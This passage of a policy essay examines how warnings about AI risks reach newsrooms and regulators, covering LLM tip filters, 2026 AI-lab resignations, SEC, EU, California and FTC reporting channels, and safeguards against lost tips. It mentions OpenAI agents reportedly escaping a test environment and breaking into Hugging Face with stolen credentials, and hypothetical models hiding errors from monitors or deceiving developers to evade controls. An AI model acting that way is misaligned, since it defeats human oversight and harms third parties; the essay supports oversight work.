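The models were much worse at judging which examples mattered. Their ratings matched the average human rating exactly in only 14% to 46% of cases. They came within one point in 72% to 92%, but that is easy on a five-point scale. By *R*², one of the study's measures, every model had larger squared errors than if every example had been given the same score, the human average. Some of this error probably came from the models generally rating too high, which matters less for ranking because adding a point to every score leaves the order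 unchanged.

However, the human ratings were an unreliable standard. Agreement between pairs of researchers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.03 to 0.29, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If three people who know a subject well disagree this much about what is newsworthy, a sender's chances also depend heavily on which journalist opens the message.

Hagar and colleagues then ran the program with o3 for a week on articles from Google Alerts. It extracted 274 examples from 89 articles, and one of the researchers, a reporter on this beat, reviewed a random 20. The model gave a 4 or 5 to only half of the examples that the reporter rated that high. The reporter's average rating was 3.47, so many of the 20 probably counted as highly newsworthy, and choosing the same number at random might not have done much worse. The estimate is also rough because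 the sample was so small.

The model overrated vague descriptions of new technology and underrated practical effects. A filter with this tendency could miss warnings like the pharmacist's letter, which describes a mundane fault with serious consequences. The model also processed each article separately, so it didn't detect when two described the same thing. When two strangers report the same danger to a tip line, each report makes the other more credible, but a filter that processes one message at a time would miss the connection.

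The texts were published articles, many from the trade press, and the task did not include checking whether claims were true. Tips are often incomplete and sometimes false, so the models may perform worse on tip lines than these results suggest. The program also sends each text to OpenAI for processing, which would be a risk for confidential tips about that company.

No newsroom appears to have published the share of credible tips it loses, with or without filtering software. Arguments for and against newsroom filters therefore rely on tests using other material and on the warnings that did become public.

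### How the warnings of autumn 2026 became public

Five people who had worked at leading AI companies publicly criticized those companies in September and October 2026. No published account describes any of them using a newsroom's general inbox.

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on the social network X on September 8. Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), an Associated Press story. (The true number of people was probably lower. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, gives a count of 115 million views, and one person can view a post several times.)

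Sources usually contact newsrooms, but in this case Associated Press reporters wrote to Coxon, who did not reply. Coxon gave an interview to Axios the day after the announcement. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied on X that "Jacob is correct here" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few whistleblowers get public support from a senior colleague who still works at the company.

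David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, explained his resignation in an essay in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error" and should learn from the layered safeguards of nuclear plants. A week later he gave NPR an interview, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (Simon, 2026). An essay has to get past an editor, so Robinson or someone acting for him must have contacted the magazine privately. The reports don't describe how.

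The third warning came from Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety team. On October 8 they published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight groups, and each linked to it on X. They urged OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and keep its promise to let in outside safety monitors. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), another Associated Press story, OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns.

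All three warnings therefore reached the public through open publication, though private contacts with reporters may have played a part in the wider story. The Wall Street Journal reported the firings on October 1, a week before the letter. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that The Information had published an article on September 1 about concerns over monitoring OpenAI's Astra model, and that the three researchers deny being its source. Someone presumably spoke to The Information, but it isn't public whether that person first made contact by phone, Signal or email.

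### Who can do without the inbox

These cases count against the fourth premise, that warnings lost to filters would not reach journalists by any other route. Even if every newsroom's spam filter had discarded every email about AI that autumn, Coxon's posts, Robinson's essay and the researchers' letter could still have appeared. Other journalists would have found them too, since many look for stories on social media.

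An unknown sender couldn't count on the same result. X uses software to rank posts, and that software spread Coxon's warning. A hospital pharmacist with 40 followers could post the decimal-point error on the same site and reach almost nobody. Robinson's job at OpenAI also gave an editor a reason to read the essay, and a contractor who labels training data would not have had that advantage.

Publishing under one's own name also suits people who have already left their jobs. Mills reports that Coxon resigned two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Robinson had quit, and OpenAI had already fired the other three. An engineer who wants to stay employed or keep collecting evidence needs a confidential route, and may not know any reporter to call.

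Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but that he worried about what pressure might lead it to do. Robinson cited an incident that OpenAI had itself disclosed in July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. People can make broad criticisms or discuss a known incident without handing over secret documents. An engineer with unpublished test logs can't safely post them on X, so the public success of general warnings is weak evidence about specific, checkable ones.

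This evidence also has survivorship bias, because the same five names would be public whether newsrooms had lost fifty other AI warnings that autumn or none. I think the cases show that filters are unlikely to silence well-known insiders who are willing to speak openly, but they provide very little evidence about people who can reach a newsroom only through a tips address.

A newsroom could learn more by searching its old mail for early tips about incidents that later became public, such as the Hugging Face break-in. It would need to search the spam and deleted folders too, soon after the news broke, before the mail software emptied them.

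## Regulators' tip systems and channels for AI incidents

Unlike a newspaper, a regulator that receives a warning can order a company to hand over its test results. The best-documented tip system belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the securities markets. An AI company that misled investors about a dangerous model could be breaking securities law. In July 2024, whistleblowers from OpenAI asked the SEC to investigate the company's confidentiality agreements. A danger that had nothing to do with investors would be outside the SEC's authority.

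### How the SEC handles a tip

The SEC keeps tips, complaints and referrals from other bodies in a single system called TCR. A tipster must file a TCR form to be eligible for a reward. The reward is 10% to 30% of the money collected in a case with sanctions of more than $1 million. Anonymous tipsters can claim a reward only through a lawyer.

The SEC's Office of Market Intelligence reviews incoming tips. At least two attorneys evaluate each one, according to the National Law Review. The office assigns tips that are specific, credible and timely to other staff, who may be in a regional office, a specialist unit or an enforcement team at headquarters. It can close others with the label "No Further Action". The SEC contacts senders if it needs more information, but otherwise they shouldn't expect updates. Senders who hear nothing may therefore be unable to tell whether the SEC closed their tip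 or used it to start a confidential investigation.

In 2021 the SEC's inspector general found that the first review of a tip was cursory and could take ten minutes. That finding is old, but it allows a rough estimate of the time needed to read every tip. The SEC received a record 53,753 tips, complaints and referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, nearly 19% more than the year before, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). At ten minutes each, reading them all would take about 9,000 hours, or a year's work for four or five people. Having a second person read each one would double that. The SEC clearly has enough lawyers to glance at every tip, unlike the hypothetical office that could read only 5% of its mail. At an hour per tip, the SEC would need about 27 people.

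Tips from whistleblowers make up about half of the total. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips, including about 12,000 from two people, who averaged 16 a day each. The same two sent more than 14,000 the year before. If the overall totals include these tips, the number from everyone else rose by about a third in a year, compared with the official overall increase of 19%. *SEC and state regulators tighten grip on fraud in fiscal 2026* (Randall, 2026) puts the latest year's whistleblower tips at about 26,000.

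A rule that moved the two prolific senders' tips to the back of the queue would save about 2,000 hours of reading a year, at ten minutes a tip. It would delay any true warning they sent but wouldn't affect anyone else. A filter that learned from their tips to rank a subject or writing style lower could do more damage, because other people's warnings might share those features.

Two people sent 44% of the tips, so the SEC's figures on subject matter may be a poor guide to what other whistleblowers report. Whistleblowers choose a category for each tip, and 11% of tips went under corporate disclosures and financials, where an engineer would probably put a claim that an AI company had misled investors about safety tests.

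The number of rewards doesn't measure how many tips deserved attention. In the latest fiscal year the SEC awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, according to *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale. That is about one person for every 400 tips received. But rewards usually come years after the tip, and a useful tip earns nothing if the case brings in too little money.

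### A whistleblower the SEC turned down

In February 2026 the SEC rejected a whistleblower award claim from someone who had reported a company more than two years before the agency began investigating it. The SEC withheld the names and most of the details from its *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claim* (2026). The claimant filed several tips, most of them between June and August of one year. Enforcement staff later opened their own inquiry after seeing news reports about the company and reviewing its public filings. The case ended with sanctions of more than $1 million, and the claimant asked for a share.

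The SEC refused because the tips had not led to the case. The investigators declared that they had neither received nor reviewed them, and a search of their records found none. The SEC had closed every tip with "No Further Action", including one that arrived after the inquiry had started, and had not forwarded any to the investigators. The claimant had also spoken to someone in the SEC's examinations division and said that this person filed a tip too. The SEC concluded that the division and the investigators had never discussed the claimant's information.

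The order establishes that the investigators on this case never saw the tips, but someone else at the SEC may have read them before closing them. If two attorneys reviewed each tip as usual, people read the tips and rejected them. Sadoudi (2026), in *SEC’s Misuse of TCR System Has Consequences for SEC Whistleblowers*, goes further than the order and writes that the claimant lost because SEC officials had not read the tip. The SEC also rejected the claimant's argument that investigators had used the information, but Sadoudi, an intern at a law firm that represents whistleblowers, writes as if the order had accepted it.

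It is also unclear whether the SEC was wrong to close the tips. According to the order, they mainly concerned a different allegation and retaliation against the claimant, and all but one predated the misconduct in the case. The SEC blacked out both allegations, so outsiders can't judge how closely they were related or whether the tips were early signs of the same trouble.

The tip that arrived during the inquiry is more worrying, because investigators were already examining the company and an insider's tip about it could have been useful even if it concerned something else. The claimant pointed out that the SEC's Enforcement Manual requires investigators to search the tip system periodically. The SEC replied that this didn't matter, because the staff had declared that they never received or reviewed the tips. That is a reasonable answer to a claim for money, since the law rewards only information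 that helped. But it doesn't explain whether anyone searched or, if they did, why they didn't find the tips.

As with the infant complaint that FDA inspectors at Sturgis didn't know about, one part of an agency held information about a company that another part was investigating. Fairly simple software could help by alerting investigators whenever a tip names a company they are investigating. It would not have to judge whether the tip was credible.

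Claims for rewards give the SEC an unusual chance to discover lost warnings, because someone who reported a fraud in vain, unlike someone who wrote to a legislator in vain, has a financial reason to come back when the SEC wins a case. The SEC's annual report lists, among the reasons for denying awards, that the information "was never provided to Enforcement staff". The SEC issued final denials to 275 people in the 2025 fiscal year, but the report doesn't break them down by reason. Many of the 275 may have had nothing useful to report, and the SEC barred five people that year for making repeated frivolous claims. Even a complete breakdown would leave out tips about frauds that the SEC never pursued.

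### The proposal to sort tips by specificity

Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* (2026) proposes using generative AI for the initial sorting of tips. In it, three consultants at the economic consulting firm Cornerstone Research suggest that a model categorize tips by how specific and verifiable the allegations are, so that staff can concentrate on the most complex and credible leads. They also suggest grouping tips that mention the same people, companies or suspicious behavior, which could reveal a scheme that looked like a series of isolated incidents. They warn that a model's errors could overwhelm investigators with false leads or give them a false sense of security.

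It is unclear how much the SEC already uses AI to triage tips. An SEC web page (2024, since updated) describes a task force created in August 2025 to speed up the agency's use of AI. The SEC also has a new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics, named after the federal government's current term for AI. WilmerHale expects the office to spot anomalies earlier and speed up document review. Document review usually means searching the files that a company hands over during an investigation, which is different from deciding which tips to investigate. The consultants treat AI triage of tips as something the SEC could adopt, and it is safest to regard it as a proposal.

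Sorting by specificity would work well for an engineer who sends test logs, dates and the name of a model. It would work less well for a contractor who labels data for an AI company and tells the SEC that the company seems to have left some of the model's failures out of the safety figures it showed investors. The contractor is right, but has no copies and doesn't know who made the decision.

A model would probably give the contractor's tip a low score for specificity and perhaps a lower one for verifiability. But the SEC could check the claim by comparing the company's labeling records with its presentation to investors. Verifiability depends on what the regulator can obtain, which a model would miss if it checked only for attached evidence. The SEC could instead have the model list the documents that would confirm or refute each tip, which in this case should include the labeling records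 and the presentation.

The contractor's message gives too few specific reasons to count yet as a credible warning in the sense used here. A single phone call could supply them, but the SEC would never make that call if a filter had closed the tip.

A lawyer with ten minutes might also close the contractor's tip. The attorneys already look for tips that are specific, credible and timely, so the consultants' criteria would add little. But lawyers vary, and one might remember a similar complaint or have a hunch about the company. A model would probably give every tip like the contractor's the same low score. A test with planted tips would reveal this only if some of them were vague.

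The same model could help the vague tips if the SEC used it to divide up its lawyers' time. The SEC receives about 1,000 tips, complaints and referrals a week, and reading each for ten minutes takes 10,000 minutes. If the model's notes let the lawyers deal with the 600 clearest tips in five minutes each, they would have 17.5 minutes for each of the other 400. (I invented the 600 and the five minutes, and lawyers who trusted the model too much might not use the extra time well.)

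Ranking by specificity would also conflict with another SEC rule, which lets the agency reduce a reward if the whistleblower waited too long. The agency did so eight times in fiscal year 2025. The rule gives insiders a reason to report early, when they are likely to have the least evidence. A contractor who waited for documents would have a better chance of passing the filter but might receive less money, and investors might lose more in the meantime.

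Detail is also easy to fake, so the filter could favor a careful liar over an honest contractor who admits not knowing who was responsible.

Grouping related tips could make up for some of these weaknesses, but only if the software compares new tips with those the SEC has closed. If it discards a vague tip in January, it can't link that tip to a related one in June.

### The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool

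The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models. On November 24, 2025, it opened an online tool where people can report suspected breaches they learn of through their work with a model's developer. They can write in any official EU language, attach files and leave out their names.

The tool encrypts each report and gives the sender a secure inbox, where they can read updates and answer the AI Office's questions without revealing who they are. This would suit the engineer whose new email account and encrypted logs might look suspicious to a spam filter. It would also suit the contractor, because the AI Office could ask which safety figures looked wrong. But a sender who never reopened the inbox would miss the question, and staff might give up on a claim they could have checked.

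The EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people from retaliation for reporting breaches of certain EU laws, did not cover the AI Act until August 2, 2026, eight months after the tool launched. Until then, people who used the tool had to rely on its confidentiality or show that their report also concerned a subject already covered, such as product safety or data protection. To be protected, a sender must have reasonable grounds for believing the report is true but doesn't have to be right.

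A report to the tool should concern a breach of the AI Act. Such a requirement can leave out dangers that are not yet illegal, which was the problem for the OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who complained about confidentiality agreements in 2024. Article 55 partly solves this by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so failing to deal with a known danger could be a breach even if nobody has been hurt.

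### When companies have to report incidents

Article 55 of the AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" to tell the AI Office about serious incidents involving those models without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2, 2025, with two more years for models already on the market. The Commission gained the power to fine these developers on August 2, 2026.

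A voluntary code of practice sets more precise deadlines for the developers that signed it. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved.

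Article 73 covers *high-risk* AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid. The company that provides the system reports to a national market surveillance authority. The company normally has up to 15 days, but only 10 if someone has died and 2 if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. It can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

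Article 73 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. But in May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules on high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. The reporting duty applies only to systems classified as high-risk, so it will probably produce few reports before December 2027.

These deadlines create a form of triage without software, because a company has to decide how serious an incident is before anyone at the regulator reads about it. This works if the company is honest and recognizes what happened. A company that blamed a death on human error could miss the ten-day deadline without realizing it applied.

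Both articles also concern harm that has already occurred. The engineer's warning is that a model about to go on sale hides its errors from the company's monitors. That model might be very dangerous, but its behavior would not be a serious incident under the AI Act. The whistleblower tool is a better route for the warning because it doesn't require an incident.

### California's reporting form

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, comes closer to covering the engineer's case. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

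SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three require actual harm: injuries or deaths caused by stolen or altered model weights, injuries or deaths caused by a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The engineer's model might qualify under the fourth even before anyone had been hurt. But the threshold is high, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

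Members of the public can also use the reporting form, so the engineer wouldn't have to wait for the company. The form asks for the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether the company was using the model internally. These fields should help staff find the important facts without a summary.

The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to review reports from developers but only allows it to review reports from the public. This rule resembles the one in the simulation by Cebrian and colleagues, in which a supervisor who favored expert reports neglected problems that ordinary users had noticed. There are good reasons for the rule, since developers know more about their models and a public form could attract thousands of complaints about rude chatbots. But developers also have the most to lose from an honest report, and an overloaded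 office could lawfully leave the engineer's report unread.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage AI safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. That list doesn't include the Office of Emergency Services, so an engineer who used the office's reporting form might have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law to a government agency. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the sender monthly updates.

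The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymized, combined information about incidents every year, starting January 1, 2027. The individual reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Outsiders will therefore see roughly how many incidents the office reviewed but can't search the reports for a warning it overlooked.

### Complaints about chatbots to the FTC

People who have been harmed by a chatbot, or have watched one harm a relative, are more likely to know of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) than of any of these channels. The FTC accepts complaints from anyone and adds them to Consumer Sentinel, a database that law enforcement agencies can search, but it tells people that it can't resolve individual complaints.

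In 2025 the magazine Wired used a public records request to obtain 200 complaints filed between January 2023 and August 2025 that mentioned ChatGPT. Most were about ordinary consumer problems, such as trouble canceling a subscription. Seven alleged that the chatbot had contributed to severe delusions, paranoia or spiritual crises. In one, from March 2025, a mother reported that ChatGPT was advising her son not to take his prescribed medication.

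Those seven were 3.5% of the 200 complaints about ChatGPT, and a summary of the main themes could easily have mentioned only subscriptions. The 200 were a tiny part of the database, which received about 12 million reports in 2023 and 2024 alone. An investigator would have needed a reason to search for "ChatGPT", but could then have read all 200 complaints in an afternoon.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test companion chatbots and monitor them for harm to children. It is not known whether the complaints helped prompt the orders. Lawsuits and news reports about teenagers who had died after long conversations with chatbots had already drawn attention to the subject, so the FTC might well have acted without the complaints. The mother's complaint came to public attention through a reporter's request for records, as did the first complaint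 about the Abbott plant. Wired published its article about seven months after the mother complained.

### The channels compared

| Channel | Who may report | Deadline | Acknowledgment | First reader | Automated sorting | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC tip system | Anyone | None, but delay can reduce a reward | No updates to expect | SEC attorneys | Proposed; current use unclear | Yearly totals |
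| EU AI Office tool | People linked to a model developer through work | None | Updates through a secure inbox | AI Office | Not specified in the AI Act | Not required by the AI Act |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of models with systemic risk | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | Not specified | AI Office | Not specified | Not required |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days | Not specified | National authority | Not specified | Not required |
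| California SB 53 | Frontier developers and the public | 15 days for developers; 24 hours for imminent danger | Not specified | Office of Emergency Services, which may skip public reports | Not specified | Yearly, from January 2027 |
| FTC complaints | Anyone | None | No individual resolution | Whoever searches the database | Searchable database | Yearly totals |

None of the laws governing the AI channels prohibits automated sorting, so an agency could add it later without changing who may report or the questions on the form. For now, the legal definitions probably exclude more warnings than any software does. Under these definitions, some channels accept reports only from companies, some only from insiders, and some only about harm that has already happened.

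In principle, an engineer at a large developer that sells its model in Europe has fairly good reporting options. The engineer could use the EU tool, California's form and, if the company had misled investors, the SEC's system. Different people would receive each report, so one mistake would be less likely to lose all three.

The hospital pharmacist who noticed the missing decimal points has fewer options. The pharmacist doesn't work with a model developer, the fault probably isn't a catastrophic risk under California law, and it has nothing to do with investors. Only the FTC's channel in the table is clearly open to the report, which would be one of millions there. The pharmacist could also write to the FDA if the software counted as a medical device, but might not know whether it did.

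## Safeguards and what each would cost

Most safeguards against lost warnings cost little to set up. They mainly require staff time, which offices install filters to save, so few offices could spare enough time for all of them.

### Keeping what the filter discards

An office that keeps rejected messages can recover a warning that its filter rejected by mistake. The filter moves each rejected message to an archive instead of deleting it, and a log records when the message arrived, which version of the filter rejected it and why. If the mail gateway refuses a message outright, the office never receives the text, but it can still log the sender, the time and the reason.

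The FDA could recover the first Abbott complaint after 15 months because nobody had deleted the archived email. A one-year retention rule would have erased it on February 19, 2022, two days after the recall and about four months before a reporter asked for it. Two years seems a safer minimum retention period.

The hypothetical office discards 9,500 messages a week. At 100 kilobytes each, they would take up about 50 gigabytes a year, which costs very little to store. The risk to privacy is a bigger problem. The archive would contain whistleblowers' names and employers, which a hacker or a lawyer with a court order might obtain. The EU Whistleblower Directive requires organizations to record every report they receive but to keep it no longer than is necessary and proportionate. An office that follows it would have to justify keeping reports for two years.

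An archive only helps if someone searches it. Staff could do so whenever an AI incident becomes public, and could run old discards through each new filter they install. They could also compare the log with the cases they open. If a whistleblower inbox received 40 messages in a month and staff opened 39 cases, someone should look for the missing message. This comparison would probably have exposed the FDA's mistake within weeks. Many offices already archive their mail, but nobody appears to have measured how many warnings this recovers.

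### Audits and planted warnings

Lawyers have the most experience of auditing what a search has discarded. In 2018 a federal court handling an antitrust case about the price of chicken set out a detailed method for doing so. Its special master was Maura Grossman, a specialist in legal searches. Under this method, an expert rereads about 3,000 documents: 500 that reviewers marked relevant, 500 that they marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software excluded. The auditors mix the three groups so that the expert can't tell how a document was classified, because a reader who knows that a document was discarded will expect it to be junk.

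An office could audit its filter by having someone read 100 messages that staff acted on, 100 that they filed and 400 that the filter discarded. At a minute each, that takes ten hours. Warnings are too rare for 400 discards to contain many, so the reviewer should look for any message that a person ought to have seen. If 2% of the discards fit that description, the sample will contain about eight. The audit could reveal that the filter had started discarding every message with an encrypted attachment, but it can't show whether the filter treats warnings worse than other worthwhile mail.

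An office can plant test warnings in its mail and count how many the filter misses. Airport screeners also have to catch something that rarely appears, and in 2015 undercover testers from the US Department of Homeland Security reportedly got mock weapons or explosives past them in 67 of 70 attempts. No office appears to have published a similar test of its mail.

Writing a hundred realistic test warnings would take 25 hours at 15 minutes each, and staff would spend more time handling each one that got through the filter. A convincing test might also lead someone to phone the company it accuses, so one senior employee should keep a list of the tests and stop each one before anyone acts on it outside the office. The results will also look better than they should if staff learn to recognize the tests or a vendor adjusts its filter to pass them.

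Planted tests can also miss one-off mistakes. The FDA's staff might have handled a test email correctly the day after they archived the real one, so an office should also compare the messages it receives with the cases it opens.

### Receipts and deadlines

A sender who knows that a warning was lost can try another route. The Whistleblower Directive gives national authorities seven days to acknowledge a report, unless the sender asks them not to or doing so might reveal the sender's identity. They then have three months, or six in justified cases, to tell the sender what they have done or plan to do about the report, and why. An employee who receives a report by mistake must promptly forward it, unaltered, to the staff responsible. Legislators and newsrooms don't have to follow these rules for their mail, but they could adopt them.

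Under the same rules, the FDA would have had to acknowledge the Abbott whistleblower's first complaint by February 26, 2021. If no acknowledgment came, the whistleblower's lawyer could have tried again in March instead of October. The rules would have helped less with the second complaint. FDA staff acknowledged it on October 21, so feedback would have been due by January 21, ten days before inspectors entered the plant. The agency could have met that deadline just by writing that it was planning an inspection.

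The directive gives its deadlines some force by legally protecting senders who go public after an authority fails to take appropriate action in time.

Software can send receipts at almost no cost, but an automatic receipt shows only that the message arrived. A useful receipt goes out after someone has opened the message and includes a case number and a date by which the sender can expect to hear more. Otherwise it may falsely reassure the sender, as a legislator's form letter can. Feedback is expensive because staff have to write it. At ten minutes for each of the roughly 1,000 tips, complaints and referrals the SEC receives a week, the work would occupy four people full-time. Feedback could also reveal a confidential investigation. European authorities already work to these deadlines, but there seem to be no figures on how many warnings this has saved.

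### Verified identity, fees and rate limits

An office could let people who prove their identity bypass the spam filter, as Google now does for political campaigns. Schmitz and colleagues recommend adding digital identity checks to the government services most exposed to floods of requests, because the checks would let those services limit each person's requests automatically and would make bad-faith requests harder to submit. More than 100 jurisdictions already have some form of digital identity, though its quality varies widely.

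The burden falls mostly on people with a reason to hide their identity. AIWI, which advises insiders at AI companies, cites research finding that over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under US federal whistleblower laws involve people who reported a problem inside their own company. The figure shows why an engineer might refuse to give a name, but it doesn't show that writing to a regulator is safer, because most whistleblowers probably go to their employer first.

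Even an optional identity check can hurt anonymous senders. If staff can read 500 messages a week and they read 400 from verified senders, they have time for only 100 anonymous ones. An office could prevent this by reserving a fixed share of its reading time for unverified mail.

Someone else can also vouch for a sender. The SEC lets anonymous tipsters claim rewards through a lawyer, and cryptographic tools can prove that a person controls an email address at a particular company without revealing which address. Neither method does much to protect the sender's anonymity if only three people at the company have seen the test logs.

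Fees are quicker to introduce. At $5 a message, a campaign would have to pay $10,000 to send 2,000 false warnings. The engineer could afford $5, but a card payment would reveal the engineer's name. The fee might deter a badly paid contractor, while a rich company that wanted to bury a complaint would pay it. According to Schmitz and colleagues, Australia has considered bringing back fees for freedom-of-information requests after a wave of AI-written ones, and many jurisdictions prohibit fees for welfare applications.

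Rate limits exclude fewer people. A limit of one tip per person per day would have cut the 12,000 tips a year from the SEC's two most prolific whistleblowers to at most 730, without affecting anyone who wrote once. Lawyers and nonprofits that report for many clients would need an exemption.

An office can limit how many messages each person sends only if it can tell people apart. Anyone can open more email accounts, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to block automated visitors, no longer reliably stop them. Schmitz and colleagues consider this kind of friction proven to work against surges in volume, but nobody has counted the honest warnings it deters.

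### Claims that always go to a person

An office could guard against a triage model's mistakes with a rule that sends certain warnings to a person whatever their score. The rule might cover any message that names an AI system or its developer and alleges an injury, hidden test results or a model that evades its controls. It would catch the pharmacist's letter about the missing decimal point and the engineer's email. It could miss the contractor's message, which says only that some failures seem to be missing from the safety figures.

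In an ordinary week the rule might select 60 messages, which staff could read in two hours at two minutes each. If a campaign then sent another 2,000 messages with allegations that met the rule's criteria, staff would need nearly 70 hours to read everything selected. With ten hours available, they could read about one in seven.

The office could set aside fixed hours for these messages so that a flood of them wouldn't take time from other mail. When there are too many to read, staff should choose at random, because a campaign can learn to write messages that a model ranks highly but can only improve its odds in a random draw by sending more. Software could also group near-identical messages, provided it shows staff any sentence that appears in only one of them. The office could tell the public which kinds of claim get a human reader but keep the exact triggers private.

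No one seems to have published a test of such a rule for office mail. The FDA's record suggests that a written rule isn't enough, since its staff failed to pass on some reports of possible harm from infant formula. The rule should also name someone who can act on a warning, not an intern who can only reply with form letters.

### A second model and a list of isolated claims

An office could run models from two makers and pass on any message that either one selects. If each model loses 20% of warnings and their errors overlap about as much as in the tests by Gorbett and colleagues, the two together will lose about 8%, which raises recall from 80% to about 92%.

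The second model also sends staff more mail. Suppose each model selects 500 messages and 200 of these are the same, so staff receive 800. If they still have time for only 500, they might read the 200 that both models chose and half of the other 600. They would find 68% of the warnings in the first group and 12% in the second, a total of 80%, the same as with one model. To get the full benefit, they would have to read the remaining 300 messages, which takes ten hours a week at two minutes each. In an office that receives five warnings a week, staff who did this extra reading would find about three more warnings every five weeks.

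The office could save money by using the second model only on messages about the first model's maker, where favoritism is the concern. It could also remove company names before scoring. Hiding such labels worked in the tests by Betley and colleagues, but a model might recognize a company from the details of a warning. The office also has to ask vendors which model their product uses, because two brands of filter may run on the same one.

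Summaries need a different safeguard. A second part of the mail report could list every specific factual claim about an AI system, even if only one person made it, with a short quotation and a link to the original letter. Software can check that each quotation appears word for word in the letter, which would catch invented claims but not missing ones. Staff would spend perhaps an hour a week reading the originals.

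The best evidence for this comes from lawsuits, where Dou and colleagues found that asking about one item at a time recovered far more than summarizing. Cunningham and colleagues found that summarizing each speech separately also helped with parliamentary debates. But they cite earlier work in which summarizing in steps helped with scientific papers and made results worse for every other kind of text tested. They suggest that the steps have to follow a real structure in the material. Letters from the public are less regular than speeches, so an office should test the method on its own mail.

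### RadicalxChange's pilot in Congress

RadicalxChange has proposed a larger change to how Congress reads its mail. In a submission to a House subcommittee, it suggests a pilot in five to ten volunteer members' offices from both parties. The offices would use existing open-source software to group constituents' messages, and the pilot would measure staff hours saved and the accuracy of the summaries.

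*Bridging* is the software's preference for positions that unite people who usually disagree. To cheat, a campaign would have to invent many constituents who disagree about everything except its demand. RadicalxChange expects checks on where messages come from to catch this, but those checks might also cause problems for anonymous senders.

RadicalxChange's case for the pilot gives no formula, but it cites vTaiwan, a Taiwanese public consultation that used software called Polis. People on Polis vote on one another's statements, and the software groups them by how they vote. For each statement, it calculates (*A* + 1)/(*N* + 2) in every group, where *N* is the number of people in the group who saw the statement and *A* is the number who agreed with it. It then multiplies the results for all the groups.

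Suppose 50 people in each of two groups see the statement "Hospitals should test AI before using it." If 45 agree in one group and 40 in the other, the score is 46/52 × 41/52, or about 0.70. The same people then see the pharmacist's statement that a particular program drops decimal points. Nobody else has used the program, so everyone except the pharmacist sensibly passes. The score is 2/52 × 1/52, or about 0.0007. Even if ten people in each group had seen the fault themselves, the score would be only about 0.04.

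Staff would therefore probably miss a lone technical warning if they read only the top of a list ranked this way. Bridging measures agreement, and people who know nothing about a fault can't agree that it exists. RadicalxChange says bridging keeps minority positions from being drowned out, and it may well do so for an opinion that a small group shares. Mail is also harder to score than votes, because the software has to infer what each writer thinks about subjects the letter doesn't mention.

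The pilot could still be useful if the offices listed isolated factual claims separately before grouping the rest. It would also be a good chance to plant test warnings. Twenty in each office would give 100 to 200 tests, enough to estimate recall to within about eight percentage points. Without these tests, the offices could report many hours saved and accurate summaries of opinion even if the tools had lost every warning. RadicalxChange describes the tools as tested rather than experimental, but its examples are mostly public consultations, and no results from congressional mail exist yet.

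### Evaluators inside AI companies

Outside evaluators who work inside an AI company can look for dangers themselves and publish what they find, without relying on anyone to read a message. Anthropic and OpenAI announced such arrangements in autumn 2026.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But Anthropic can require METR to redact some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

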